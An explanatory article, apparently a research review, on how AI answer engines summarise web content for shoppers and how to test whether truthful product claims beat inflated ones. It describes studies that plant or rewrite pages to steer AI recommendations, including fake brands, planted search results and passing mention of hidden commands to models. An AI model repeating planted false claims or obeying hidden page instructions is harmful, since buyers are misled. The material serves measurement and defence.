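# Manipulation of AI summaries of web content: how to test whether honest product claims are rewarded, and how to limit gaming

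## How AI summaries of the web are made and who tries to influence them

A retrieval-based summary is an answer that a language model writes from web pages fetched for the question, usually with links to some of those pages. Products that give such answers are called answer engines. Google AI Overviews, the block of text above Google's ordinary search results, is probably the most widely seen; ChatGPT search and Perplexity are others. People ask all of them shopping questions, and the answers often name particular products, so many sellers now write with these systems in mind, some truthfully and some with fake reviews or invented facts.

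Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages so that they rank higher in ordinary search results. The newer practice of generative engine optimisation (GEO), named in a 2023 research paper, means changing or placing content so that an answer engine cites, repeats or recommends it. A seller can do this on its own site or in user-generated content (UGC), which includes the forum posts, comments, reviews and self-published pages that any account holder can write. Buyers value UGC because it seems to come from people with nothing to sell, which gives sellers a reason to place content there.

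### One shopping question, stage by stage

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Google in December 2025, "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?" Martinez (2026) surveyed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and describes the path from such a question to its answer as a chain of steps, each partly random and mostly invisible from outside.

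The system first decides whether to search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. If it doesn't search, a page published last week cannot affect the answer. Products differ a great deal in how often they search. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that Perplexity's Sonar always searched, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, returned a median of zero links when it could choose whether to search. Sellers cannot influence this step because it depends on the buyer's wording and the engine's design.

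A model's training still has some influence on its answer after it searches the web. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, had GPT-4o rank well-known and little-known names from retrieved excerpts, then swapped two names throughout the excerpts and asked again. The well-known names moved 2.6 places on average and the little-known ones 4.6. So the text on the page seems to matter more for obscure brands, which include most makers of star projectors.

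The system next finds pages. Google's May 2026 guide for site owners explains that AI Overviews draw on the same index and ranking systems as ordinary search (Google, 2026). The model also generates several related queries at once, a step Google calls query fan-out. For the projector, these might concern noise, brightness or use in a child's bedroom. At this stage, a seller can let the crawler in, get the page indexed, make it eligible to appear with a snippet, include the site in the generative features through Google's Search Console tool, and supply product details through a Merchant Center feed. The seller cannot see the fan-out queries. Site owners can also keep their pages out. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* lists 21 popular publishers, including Consumer Reports, that Google's Gemini chatbot never cited and that all block the relevant crawler.

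The engine then ranks what it found and puts some of it into the context, the retrieved text supplied to the model for writing the summary. SEO helps at this stage because a relevant, well-organised page is more likely to rank near the top. But as Martinez points out, the seller sees neither the full set of retrieved pages nor their scores. The seller also cannot choose which other pages appear in the context. A page that promises a silent motor is in a weaker position if the context also includes a customer's complaint about humming.

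When the model writes the answer, the wording, figures, dates and prices on the seller's page can all affect the result, and most GEO advice aims at this step. Answers also vary by chance. Kirsten and colleagues asked five engines questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, then repeated them five minutes later. The verdict changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the engine, even with the randomness setting at zero wherever the engine offered one.

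The last step is adding citations. Engines cite only a small part of what they retrieve. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports a count in which ChatGPT cited 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. A cited page also may not support the sentence next to the link. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 separate claims and found that 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. They could not read cited social-media posts, and if all those posts supported their claims, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Sellers cannot order a citation or correct an answer that misrepresents their page.

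Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(search happens) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

In an audit by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez cites, ChatGPT searched the web in about 42% of runs. Suppose it retrieves the projector page in a fifth of those searches and cites the page in half of the cases where it retrieves it. The page then appears in about 4% of answers. An agency that raised the citation rate to 100% could truthfully advertise a perfect rate, though the page would appear in only about 8% of answers.

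### What the buyer no longer sees

A list of search results for the projector would show the maker's page, a magazine review and a forum thread about the humming motor, each with a line or two of its own text. The AI's written answer names a projector but may not mention the motor.

Kirsten and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with the responses of answer engines on yes-or-no questions, which were general rather than about products. All ten Google results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions, but the answer engines gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. The engines' responses mostly left out disagreement that a reader could have seen by scanning the results page.

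Readers can still click through to the sources, but very few do. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. People clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview itself in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without. The data are observational and the researchers make no causal claim, though the differences remained after controlling for query type and individual habits. In a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, Agarwal and Sen estimated the loss of clicks at 38%.

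Even without an Overview, 85% of visits led to no click on a result, but those searchers had the competing snippets in front of them. When there is an Overview, the list appears below it. The Overview shows up to three of its sources on a desktop screen, but may show none on a phone until the user taps for more.

### How common the summaries are and where their sources come from

Google reported in 2025 that more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. The measured share of searches that produce one depends heavily on whose searches the auditor counts.

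| Audit | Sample | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Google searches by 900 US adults, March 2025 | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 real-user queries, December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 500 Amazon product keyword queries, December 2025 | 17.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US queries, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | the 4,198 of these phrased as questions | 64.7% |
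| Xu and colleagues | the 158 of these about shopping | 14.6% |

The 51.5% and 13.7% figures are probably compatible. More than half of the trending queries concerned sport, and Google seems to hold summaries back while a topic is fresh. Grossman and colleagues ran their own set of trending queries and got an Overview for only 8.1%. For shopping, the form of the question seems to matter more than the topic. A full question is much more likely to get a written answer than a search like "star lamp projector galaxy", which usually returns an ordinary results page. The shopping data are limited, though, as Xu and colleagues' 14.6% is based on 23 Overviews. All these rates also leave out people who go straight to a chatbot and get a written answer whether or not it searches.

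Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025, including review-style questions about the 100 most-searched Amazon products. On average, 53% of the domains behind an AI Overview were missing from Google's ordinary top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top 100. In an independent audit half a year later, Xu and colleagues used quite different queries and found a similar share, with 52% of cited domains outside the top ten. They also found that 29.8% of cited domains appeared nowhere on the first page. This figure is lower because they counted every link on that page, about 32 on average.

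The overlap is even smaller for shopping questions. Grossman and colleagues measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The similarity between AI Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18 for all queries, 0.12 for product questions and 0.08 for product keywords. Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to the domains that AI tools cited for 1,000 "best of" queries on consumer topics such as laptops and hotels. Overlap with Google's top ten ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity.

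Fan-out may explain much of how this fits with Google's account that Overviews rest on its ordinary ranking, since a page that ranks nowhere for the buyer's question can rank first for one of the hidden questions. For the seller, a high position in ordinary search therefore helps less than one might expect, and a low position does not keep a page out of an Overview.

The engines cite different kinds of sources at different stages of a purchase. In 300 consumer-electronics queries, Chen and colleagues found that 59% to 86% of citations went to independent media when the buyer was comparing products, while 52% to 68% went to brands' own sites when the buyer was ready to order.

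User-generated content makes up a smaller share of AI Overview citations than its reputation suggests. Xu and colleagues traced 14.2% of citations to it, and 25.9% in shopping, compared with roughly half of the links on the results pages in both cases. But they counted only eleven large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, so a seller's anonymous blog or self-made "review site" would not show up. The share of citations open to anyone with an account and a motive must therefore be higher. More than half of the sites that Overviews cited (56.2%) appeared exactly once in 40 days. Small honest firms can be cited this way, but so can anyone else. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classed 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages as highly likely to be AI-generated, though that does not make them false.

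### Who wants what

An honest seller wants AI answers to include the true claims on its pages, and wants to know when they don't. Modern Retail's *Marketers optimize GEO strategies amid the effects of zero-click search* draws on a survey of 142 brand and agency professionals, of whom 37% said that AI had cut their search traffic from people at the early, browsing stage, and 32% saw no change. In the same article, an SEO director at the agency Tinuiti complained that the AI platforms provide no data. Google now offers a performance report for its generative features, which provides some of this data, but only for Google's own products.

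GEO agencies and monitoring firms sell services to clients who face that uncertainty. They earn their fee when a client becomes visible, whether or not the client's claims are true, and they benefit from presenting GEO as a new craft. Google has the opposite interest and tells site owners that good pages and ordinary SEO are enough. Neither side has much evidence. Martinez found no technique in the surveyed studies that had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what buyers then do.

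Fraudsters use the same channel but need it for less time. A fraudulent projector brand needs the answer to name it only until the refund requests pile up, and it can then come back under another name. Martinez points out that a helpful rewrite and a hidden command to the model both change the text that the engine takes in. Because honest and dishonest brands both seek visibility this way, they have to be told apart by truthfulness, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions.

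Reviewers, from magazines to forum regulars, produce most of the evidence that could contradict a false claim, and the professional ones need readers to fund that work. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cite. If readers stop clicking through to such pages, fewer people will test projectors. Publishers who block AI crawlers in protest also withhold their test results from the summaries.

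The platforms need buyers to trust their answers, and they also sell advertising. In *Why AI visibility now demands paid and organic GEO optimization*, Sinclair (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI visibility, urges brands to work on paid and unpaid visibility together. Buyers want a projector that works without spending an evening reading about it, which is why so few of them check the answers.

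### Two expectations

An AI search engine that reads dozens of pages might catch misleading claims that a hurried shopper would miss. If a seller calls a motor silent and a reviewer complains that it hums, the engine could leave out the claim or add a warning. This works only if somebody has written the complaint, the engine retrieves it, and the model gives it more weight than a confident sales page. Google expresses similar optimism when it says that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking favours good content and other systems block spam.

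A model cannot test a product, such as a projector, and has only text to go on. Sceptics therefore argue that whoever supplies the most text, best fitted to the question, determines most of the answer. Grossman and colleagues record an AI Overview that named the winner of a boxing match before the fight took place. Only one of the several sources it cited, a post from a satirical account, contained any such claim. This single case shows only that such errors can happen, even when other sources are available.

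The two views predict different results when an engine is given two versions of the projector page, identical except that one truthfully says the motor hums and the other falsely says it is silent. If reading widely exposes false claims, the honest version should win more recommendations. If engines repeat what people write for them, the false version should do as well or better. The result may also differ by product, because a false claim about a phone can be checked against hundreds of independent tests, while there is almost nothing to contradict one about a star projector that appears on only four pages.

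## Setting up a test of whether honest product claims are rewarded

Two versions of the projector page, one admitting that the motor hums and one falsely calling it silent, are enough for a first measurement. A tester asks the buyer's question many times with the truthful page among the sources and many times with the inflated one, then counts how often the answer recommends the projector. The truthfulness effect is the difference between the two rates:

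truthfulness effect = recommendation rate with the truthful page − recommendation rate with the inflated page

A positive effect means that the engine rewards honesty, and a negative effect means that it rewards lying. If the effect is zero, a seller loses nothing by lying, which is still a problem because lies take so little effort to write.

### What 200 runs can show

In an invented example, answers recommend the projector in 40% of 200 runs with the truthful page and in 55% of 200 runs with the inflated page. The effect is −15 percentage points. If every run is independent of the others, the standard error of the difference is

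√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.049

and the 95% interval goes from about −25 to −5. On these figures the false claim helped, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Runs on the same query are not independent, though. Suppose the 200 runs for each version consist of 20 queries asked ten times each. A query about a child's bedroom may bring up the projector nearly every time and a query about home cinemas almost never, so after the first run of each query the other nine add little information. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per query and ρ is the intraclass correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similar the runs on one query are. With ten runs per query and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 runs then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −34 and +4, so the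 same percentages are compatible with no penalty for honesty.

Asking the same 20 queries of both versions recovers part of the loss. The tester can compare the two versions within each query, which cancels out any general tendency of that query to favor the projector. The effect itself still varies between queries, since a false claim about noise may matter a great deal for a bedroom and hardly at all for a party. To capture that variation, the tester can resample whole queries instead of single runs. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) does this when it compares the sources of different engines. It draws its prompts with replacement 10,000 times and keeps everything belonging to a prompt together. It has only 15 prompts, so the resulting intervals cover uncertainty within that small set and are weak evidence about search in general. The tester also needs to resample whole products, because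 even a thousand runs on one projector give a precise estimate only for that projector.

### Separating truth from flattery

The honest page is also less flattering. A model that favors quiet projectors would produce the −15 even if it would have dropped the false claim on seeing evidence against it, because this test provides no such evidence. Two page versions alone therefore can't show whether an engine accepts false claims despite contrary evidence or just lacks that evidence.

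It helps to add a second factor, which is whether the context also contains a customer's complaint about the humming. If the engine weighs evidence, the complaint should make it mark down the inflated page more than the truthful one. If the effect were −15 without the complaint and +5 with it (invented figures again), the complaint would have shifted the effect 20 points in the honest seller's favor. If the effect stayed at −15, the engine would be ignoring the contradiction, and more reviews of the same kind would probably not help.

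A third version of the page that doesn't mention the motor is worth the extra runs, because many real sellers would rather leave out a flaw than lie about it. Comparing the other two versions with this one shows how much the honest seller loses by admitting the hum and how much the dishonest seller gains by denying it.

### From one context to all answers

The 40% and 55% above assume that the projector page is already in front of the model. In practice it has to get there, so all three factors in Martinez's formula from the previous section matter: search, retrieval and citation. A rewrite can improve one factor and damage another. In this invented case it makes the page more quotable but harder to find:

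before the rewrite: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.060

after the rewrite: 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.050

When retrieved, the new page is cited 40% more often than the old one, but over all answers it gets about a sixth fewer citations because it is retrieved less often. To break even, its chance of retrieval would have had to stay above 0.14. A tester who measured only how often each page is cited once retrieved would wrongly report that the new page did better.

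An engine can recommend the projector without having its page in its context, by drawing on training or other sites. The page's wording doesn't affect those answers. If both versions are equally easy to retrieve, the truthfulness effect over all answers is therefore the effect when the page is in the context, multiplied by the chance that it is in the context. With the figures above, that is −15 × 0.6 × 0.20 = −1.8 points.

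To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,600 independent runs per version, assuming that the answers never recommend the projector without its page. The 15-point effect would need about 170. This difference in runs is one good reason why so many experiments place the page in the context by hand, which also makes their percentages much larger than anything a seller would notice.

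A tester who discards answers without citations can't measure the first factor, the search rate. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put German shopping and consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode (Google's chat-style search) from Swiss servers. In their repeated runs, 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, which is where the previous section's 42% search rate comes from. Their explanation is that ChatGPT searches only for certain questions and tends not to for definitions, such as the difference between a notebook and a laptop. That seems likely, although they inferred the missing searches from the missing citations, and an engine can also search without citing anything. They reasonably left these answers out when comparing lists of sources, but a seller who wants to know how many buyers will come across its page has to count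 them.

### Five ways to run the test

| Design | What the tester controls | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context test | The whole list of pages | The effect of a change in a page that the model reads | Whether an engine would find the page |
| End-to-end test | A working copy of search, ranking and writing | The effect at each stage and in total | Whether commercial engines behave like the copy |
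| Search proxy with planted results | Some of the results that an agent receives | The effect on an agent that can search further | Whether the planted pages would rank |
| Audit of a live product | The questions only | What buyers get | Why they get it |
| Live planting | A page on the open web | The total effect on a real engine | Which stage produced it |

The fixed-context test is the oldest of these. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the practice, took the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them and had GPT-3.5 answer five times. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) used a fixed set of ten real search results per product for its FORGE benchmark. The main condition replaced a real brand name with an invented one and kept each page's rank, address, length and style. Because so little changes, hardly anything else could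 explain a systematic difference in the answers. The projector test can work the same way by changing only one sentence about the motor.

An end-to-end test also requires running a search engine. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) indexed 171,003 web pages and ran each query once. They then picked a page that had reached the answer-writing model, rewrote it, put it back into the index and ran the query again, tracking the page through retrieval, reranking and citation. Because every chosen page had reached the model before its rewrite, the share reaching it could only stay the same or fall, and almost any edit that disturbs the ranking scores will make it fall somewhat. Changes in rank, which they also recorded, can go either way. A placebo rewrite of similar length and no intended benefit would show how much of a measured loss comes from choosing pages this way.

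A search proxy sits between a working agent and the web. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, built one called SearchGEO, which returns ten stored Google results with the first one or first three replaced by planted pages. The agent decides whether to search again, and unrelated follow-up searches go to the real Google. This suits questions of honesty better than a frozen list of results, because an agent that reads "silent motor" can look for complaints. But the planted pages always appear in the first search, so the experiment doesn't test whether a manipulator could get them ranked that high. About 30% of the genuine stored results also contained only a snippet, because the full page was paywalled or blocked automated reading, so the agent may see less honest evidence than it would in real use.

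Most figures so far on how often engines search and whom they cite come from audits of live products. These audits are a poor way to measure the effect of truthfulness because nobody randomly assigned which products got false claims. Sellers who exaggerate may also spend more on SEO, so comparing their pages with honest ones would mix up the two causes. Auditors also need to check how they collect their data. Schulte and colleagues found that an OpenAI image server had been recorded as a source and made up 5.8% of ChatGPT's citations until they removed it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* compared automated collection with one author's signed-in browser. The AI Overview sources from the two methods were as similar as those from two automated runs (0.67 in both cases, on a 0-to-1 scale that gives more weight to the top of the list).

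Publishing both versions on the live web, waiting for the engines to find them and then querying the engines would test the whole process. It would also tell real buyers that a humming projector is silent. Luo and Chen chose not to publish their fake brands because real users would suffer the harm under study, and because nobody can take the pages back once search engines have indexed them. Chen and colleagues also kept all their false pages offline. Any seller with many products could run a milder field experiment by mentioning a known flaw on a random half of its live pages and leaving the other half unchanged. No page would contain a false claim. The result would show how much disclosing a flaw hurts a product on a real engine, but not how much lying helps.

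Martinez grades test designs from A, a field trial with controls and traffic logs, down to E, a fixed context. This order is sensible for claims about visibility on the real web but less helpful for the truthfulness effect. A fixed-context test can show that a false claim caused a recommendation, for pages the engine has already found, while even a well-run live audit, which gets a B, cannot. A tester with a limited budget should probably start with a fixed-context test and then check the result with a higher-graded design.

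### What to count

The best-known metric in the field is position-adjusted word count, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced. For one source in an answer of N sentences, it is

sum over the sentences citing the source of (words × e^(−position/N)) ÷ words in the whole answer

When a sentence cites several sources, the metric divides its word count equally among them. In an answer of four equally long sentences, a source cited in the first scores about 2.1 times as much as one cited in the last. Aggarwal and colleagues justified giving later sentences less weight by pointing to how clicks decline down an ordinary results page, but they did not observe anyone reading an AI answer. A bigger problem for a test of honesty is that the metric counts words regardless of their meaning. The maker's page can score higher when an answer cites it in a long warning against the projector than when an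 answer recommends the projector in one line.

Attack success rate, the share of trials in which the answer recommends what the manipulator wanted, is closer to what matters here. Luo and Chen call theirs the fooled rate. They compute it by searching the visible answer for the invented brand name, ignoring any reasoning the model produced before answering. This search could also count warnings against the brand, but they checked and found that in 99.0% of the fooled answers the brand was in the numbered list of recommendations.

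A yes-or-no measure misses answers that move part of the way. For example, an engine may recommend a rival projector but drop its usual remark about noisy motors. Chen and colleagues have a judge model score each answer from 0 (the reference answer) to 1 (the manipulator's claim), then subtract the score for the same query without planted pages and call the difference the output shift. For kinds of attack that almost never succeeded, the shift reached 0.3 or more in about 2.5% of the unsuccessful cases, while the average shift was slightly below zero. Some of that is probably noise, so a handful of large shifts in a test of a few hundred answers is only weak evidence of an effect.

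For the projector, the main outcome should be the recommendation, since the truthfulness effect depends on it. It takes almost no extra work to also record whether the answer repeats that the motor is silent and whether it mentions the hum.

### How much answers change on their own

A tester who knows how much results vary without any edits can better judge whether a change to the page had an effect. Several studies have used the Jaccard similarity from the previous section to measure how much the sources overlap between two runs of the same query.

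| Study | Engine | Time between runs | Source overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | Google, ordinary results | None | 0.78 |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | AI Overviews | None | 0.66 |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | Gemini | None | 0.46 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Four answer engines | Up to 24 hours | 0.32–0.43 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Four answer engines | One day | 0.34–0.42 |
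| Kirsten and colleagues | Google, ordinary results | About two months | 0.45 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | About two months | 0.18 |

A Jaccard score is usually lower than the share of each list that stays the same. Two lists of ten pages that share five have 15 distinct pages between them, so they score 5/15, or 0.33, although half of each list is unchanged. Schulte and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they read a score of 0.35 as meaning that roughly 65% of sources change from one day to the next. By the same arithmetic, the 18% overlap that Kirsten and colleagues found for AI Overviews means that somewhat under a third of the links came back two months later, compared with a little over 60% for ordinary results. Lists of unequal length lower the score further. A list of four pages scores only 0.33 against a list of twelve that contains all four. When comparing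 engines, *Scoring With the Engine* therefore uses as a baseline the overlap that would arise if each engine drew its list at random from all the pages the engines returned for that prompt.

Schulte and colleagues conclude from their two rows that most of the day-to-day variation is chance, since runs on the same day differ about as much. They may well be right, but the brands named in the answers overlapped by 0.45 to 0.59 from one day to the next and by only 0.33 to 0.48 within a day. Answers collected minutes apart should overlap at least as much as answers collected a day apart. The two collections were made in different weeks and must have differed in some other way, so it remains uncertain how much of the variation is chance and how much is real change.

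Over longer periods, real change seems to matter more. AI Overviews overlapped by 0.66 between simultaneous runs and 0.18 across two months. The figures come from separate studies with different queries, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A tester who runs the truthful page in March and the inflated page in May will mostly measure Google's changes in between, so runs of the two versions should alternate within the same hours. Kirsten and colleagues also found that the topics covered in the answers stayed much the same while the links changed, so for a buyer the instability may be milder than it looks in the table.

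This variation in answers is still enough to upset a small test. The previous section gave the rates at which engines reversed a yes-or-no verdict within five minutes with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4o with optional search did so in 9% of cases at that setting and 18% at its default setting. AI Overviews have no such setting, yet their reversal rates in the two sets of runs were 17% and 11%, so the estimates of instability are themselves somewhat unstable.

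Schulte and colleagues advise at least seven runs per prompt per day for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources, because the standard error of a brand's mention rate then falls below 0.10. That figure is an average over 43 to 51 brands in each field, many of which presumably almost never appear, which keeps their standard errors small. For a projector that appears in half of the answers, seven independent runs give a standard error of 0.19, and reaching 0.10 takes 25 runs. Martinez treats seven or eight runs as a starting point and recommends continuing until the interval is narrow enough for the decision. Average overlap also varied by prompt in the Swiss data, from below 0.2 for some to above 0.8 for others.

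### Controls

Any test needs a baseline from running the same queries with unedited pages. Luo and Chen ran 275 such cases and the invented brand never appeared, so they could attribute almost every later mention to their edits. With a real projector, engines may already recommend it, so the test has to measure the increase. If they recommend it in 30% of answers without the test page and 40% with it, the gain is ten percentage points.

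Marketing studies often use the past as their baseline instead. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) defines the lift from a recommended change as the page's score after the change minus its score before, with no randomised control. If site owners mainly fix pages that scored badly, some of those pages will improve anyway, because a bad score is partly bad luck. Martinez describes a website study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki in which visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold for pages the owners had optimised and 3.5-fold for pages they had left alone. Adjusting for that trend reduced the estimated effect to a factor of 1.82, and a placebo test gave p = 0.16, so it is unclear whether the optimisation had any effect.

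Testing several paraphrases of each query protects against results that depend on one wording. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* tested trivial edits to 200 queries, such as "what's" for "what is" or a missing question mark. On the top-weighted scale, the similarity of AI Overview sources fell from 0.69 between identical queries to 0.49 with the edits, while ordinary results fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The wording of the answers changed too. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer also lowered the overlap, so the device should stay the same throughout. Martinez suggests three to five paraphrases for each thing a buyer might want to know.

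The tester needs to shuffle or balance the order of pages in the context, because a source's position can matter more than most rewrites of its text. If the page with inflated claims came first more often, the tester would mistake the effect of its position for a reward for lying.

Sellers also react to one another. One exaggerated page among nine honest ones may stand out, but if all ten claim their product is silent, the claim may not help any of them. Martinez proposes repeating a test with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the competing pages changed. Applied to the truthfulness effect, this shows whether an honest seller is better or worse off in a market where exaggeration is normal, which a single-seller test can't show.

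Most large tests use another model to judge the answers, and its errors affect the results. A judge that correctly recognises 90% of recommendations and 90% of non-recommendations shrinks a true effect of −15 points to −12. A judge that favours confident prose, as the tested model does, would be worse because its errors would favour the inflated page. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers to product queries. Where the manipulation had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while an outside judge rated the same answers 0.30. That judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models under test and had drafted the planted pages. A Claude model agreed with it on every case in a sample, which is somewhat reassuring.

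Martinez asks that the judge come from a different model family and receive the answers in random order, without labels showing which version of the page produced each one. People should then check a sample of its judgments and report the overall agreement and the kinds of mistakes they find. In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, the automated verifier was 95.6% accurate on such a check. It is also wise to keep one outcome that needs no judge, such as whether the product's name appears in the list of recommendations.

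### A plan for the projector test

Under Martinez's measurement protocol, published in July 2026, the tester writes down before collecting any data which quantity the study will estimate: the effect within a fixed context, the total effect in a test pipeline, an association on a live product or a business result. The tester also writes down the main metric, the denominator, the exclusions and the smallest difference that would matter. Answers without a search or without citations count as results. The records should include the product, mode, model version, date, location, account type and raw answers.

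A fixed-context test of the truthfulness effect might use 30 products, each with one checkable flaw. For each product, the test would combine four paraphrases of the buyer's question, two versions of the page, and contexts with and without a complaint. Running each combination eight times gives 30 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 3,840 runs.

The order of pages changes at random from run to run, and the two versions alternate. For the analysis, Martinez suggests a logistic model with separate terms for query, engine, date and source, or a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, which here would naturally be products. If the measured effect varies between products with a standard deviation of 20 points, 30 products give an interval of about ±7.5 points around the average. Narrowing that to ±5 would take roughly 64 products. Extra repetitions on the original 30 would narrow it much less.

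## Testing how the wording of a page changes the answer

The maker of the star projector can change its page a great deal without lying. It can quote a magazine review, give the motor's noise level in decibels, or move the sentence about small bedrooms to the top. A tester who wants to know how much a false claim helps a page first has to know how much honest rewriting helps, because a dishonest page has usually been rewritten too.

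### The first experiment and its 40%

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries and tested nine rewriting strategies on the 1,000 they had set aside for testing. The table shows the rewritten page's share of the words in GPT-3.5's answers, adjusted for position. The shares of the five pages in the context add up to 100, so an average page has about a fifth before rewriting.

| Rewrite | Share of the answer |
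|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative increase of 41%, and it is the source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez complains that people often turn this figure into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The figure is the best of nine results, on one metric, for a page the experimenters had already given to the model. The page's share of an answer's weighted words rose by about eight points. The experimenters did not measure whether engines would find the rewritten page, whether they would recommend what it sold, or whether any reader would click.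 Only about a tenth of the queries were transactional, the type closest to shopping. The design also did little to ensure that the added quotations and statistics were true.

A smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial engine, produced a similar pattern. Quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1, statistics raised it to 26.2, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. This is some evidence that the effect was not limited to GPT-3.5. But as Martinez notes, the test had 200 examples and supplied the texts as uploaded files, so Perplexity did not have to search for them.

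Later researchers mostly kept the fixed context, which *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard way to compare GEO methods. Many disagreements in this field come from treating such comparisons as forecasts.

### Matching the question

Quotations and citations might help because they make a page look credible. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models respond to such signs. According to Martinez, they edited pages that gave conflicting answers to a question and looked at which edits made the model more likely to adopt a page's answer. Text that explicitly addressed the question had a strong effect, often stronger than the signs people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A projector page that opens with "quiet enough for a small bedroom" could therefore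 beat a page with a laboratory measurement further down.

The closest recent study of live engines had similar results, although it was observational. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) used the companies' APIs to put 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from late June to late September 2026. They compared pages within the same website, because a page on a popular site gets cited for reasons unrelated to its text. Pages whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations. Pages whose title matched one standard deviation more closely had 14.1% more.

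The practices that GEO advice usually recommends all seemed to help in comparisons across websites, but none had a statistically significant effect within a website.

| Feature of the page | Citations, comparing across websites | Citations, comparing within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |
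| Structured data markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

FAQ blocks appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. An agency that compares its clients' pages with everyone else's could therefore wrongly conclude that FAQ blocks earn citations, when they are only more common on sites that engines already cite. Neither a named author nor links to outside sources had an effect, though both are signs of credibility that ought to matter if engines judged pages as a careful reader does.

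The effect of matching was strongest on third-party pages, such as reviews. On the internet providers' own pages, no feature passed all five of Chen and Koudas's statistical checks. They suggest that company pages come from shared templates and so differ too little to show an effect. That is plausible, but the evidence that sellers would benefit from rewriting their own pages is still weaker than the overall figures imply.

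*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that varied eighteen factors over 252,000 trials with six models and recorded which source the answer cited first. Martinez reports that relevance to the question and position in the context mattered most, that explicit prices and recent dates also had effects, and that formatting by itself had little. Each trial injected two documents, so the experiment tests how models choose between pages already in the context.

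Word matching can distort the truthfulness test. If a buyer asks for a quiet projector, the false page ("silent motor") matches the request better than the honest page ("the motor hums"), so some of any advantage for the false page could come from the match alone. The honest page should therefore use the buyer's words too, for instance "not fully quiet, because the motor hums".

### The same rewrites on product pages

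*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the original strategies on a wider range of material, with about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. Three domains involve recommending products (general retail, video games and books) and three involve answering questions (web, news and debate). For products, the model was given about ten descriptions and recommended the best five. The researchers measured how many places the rewritten page rose in the order of citations.

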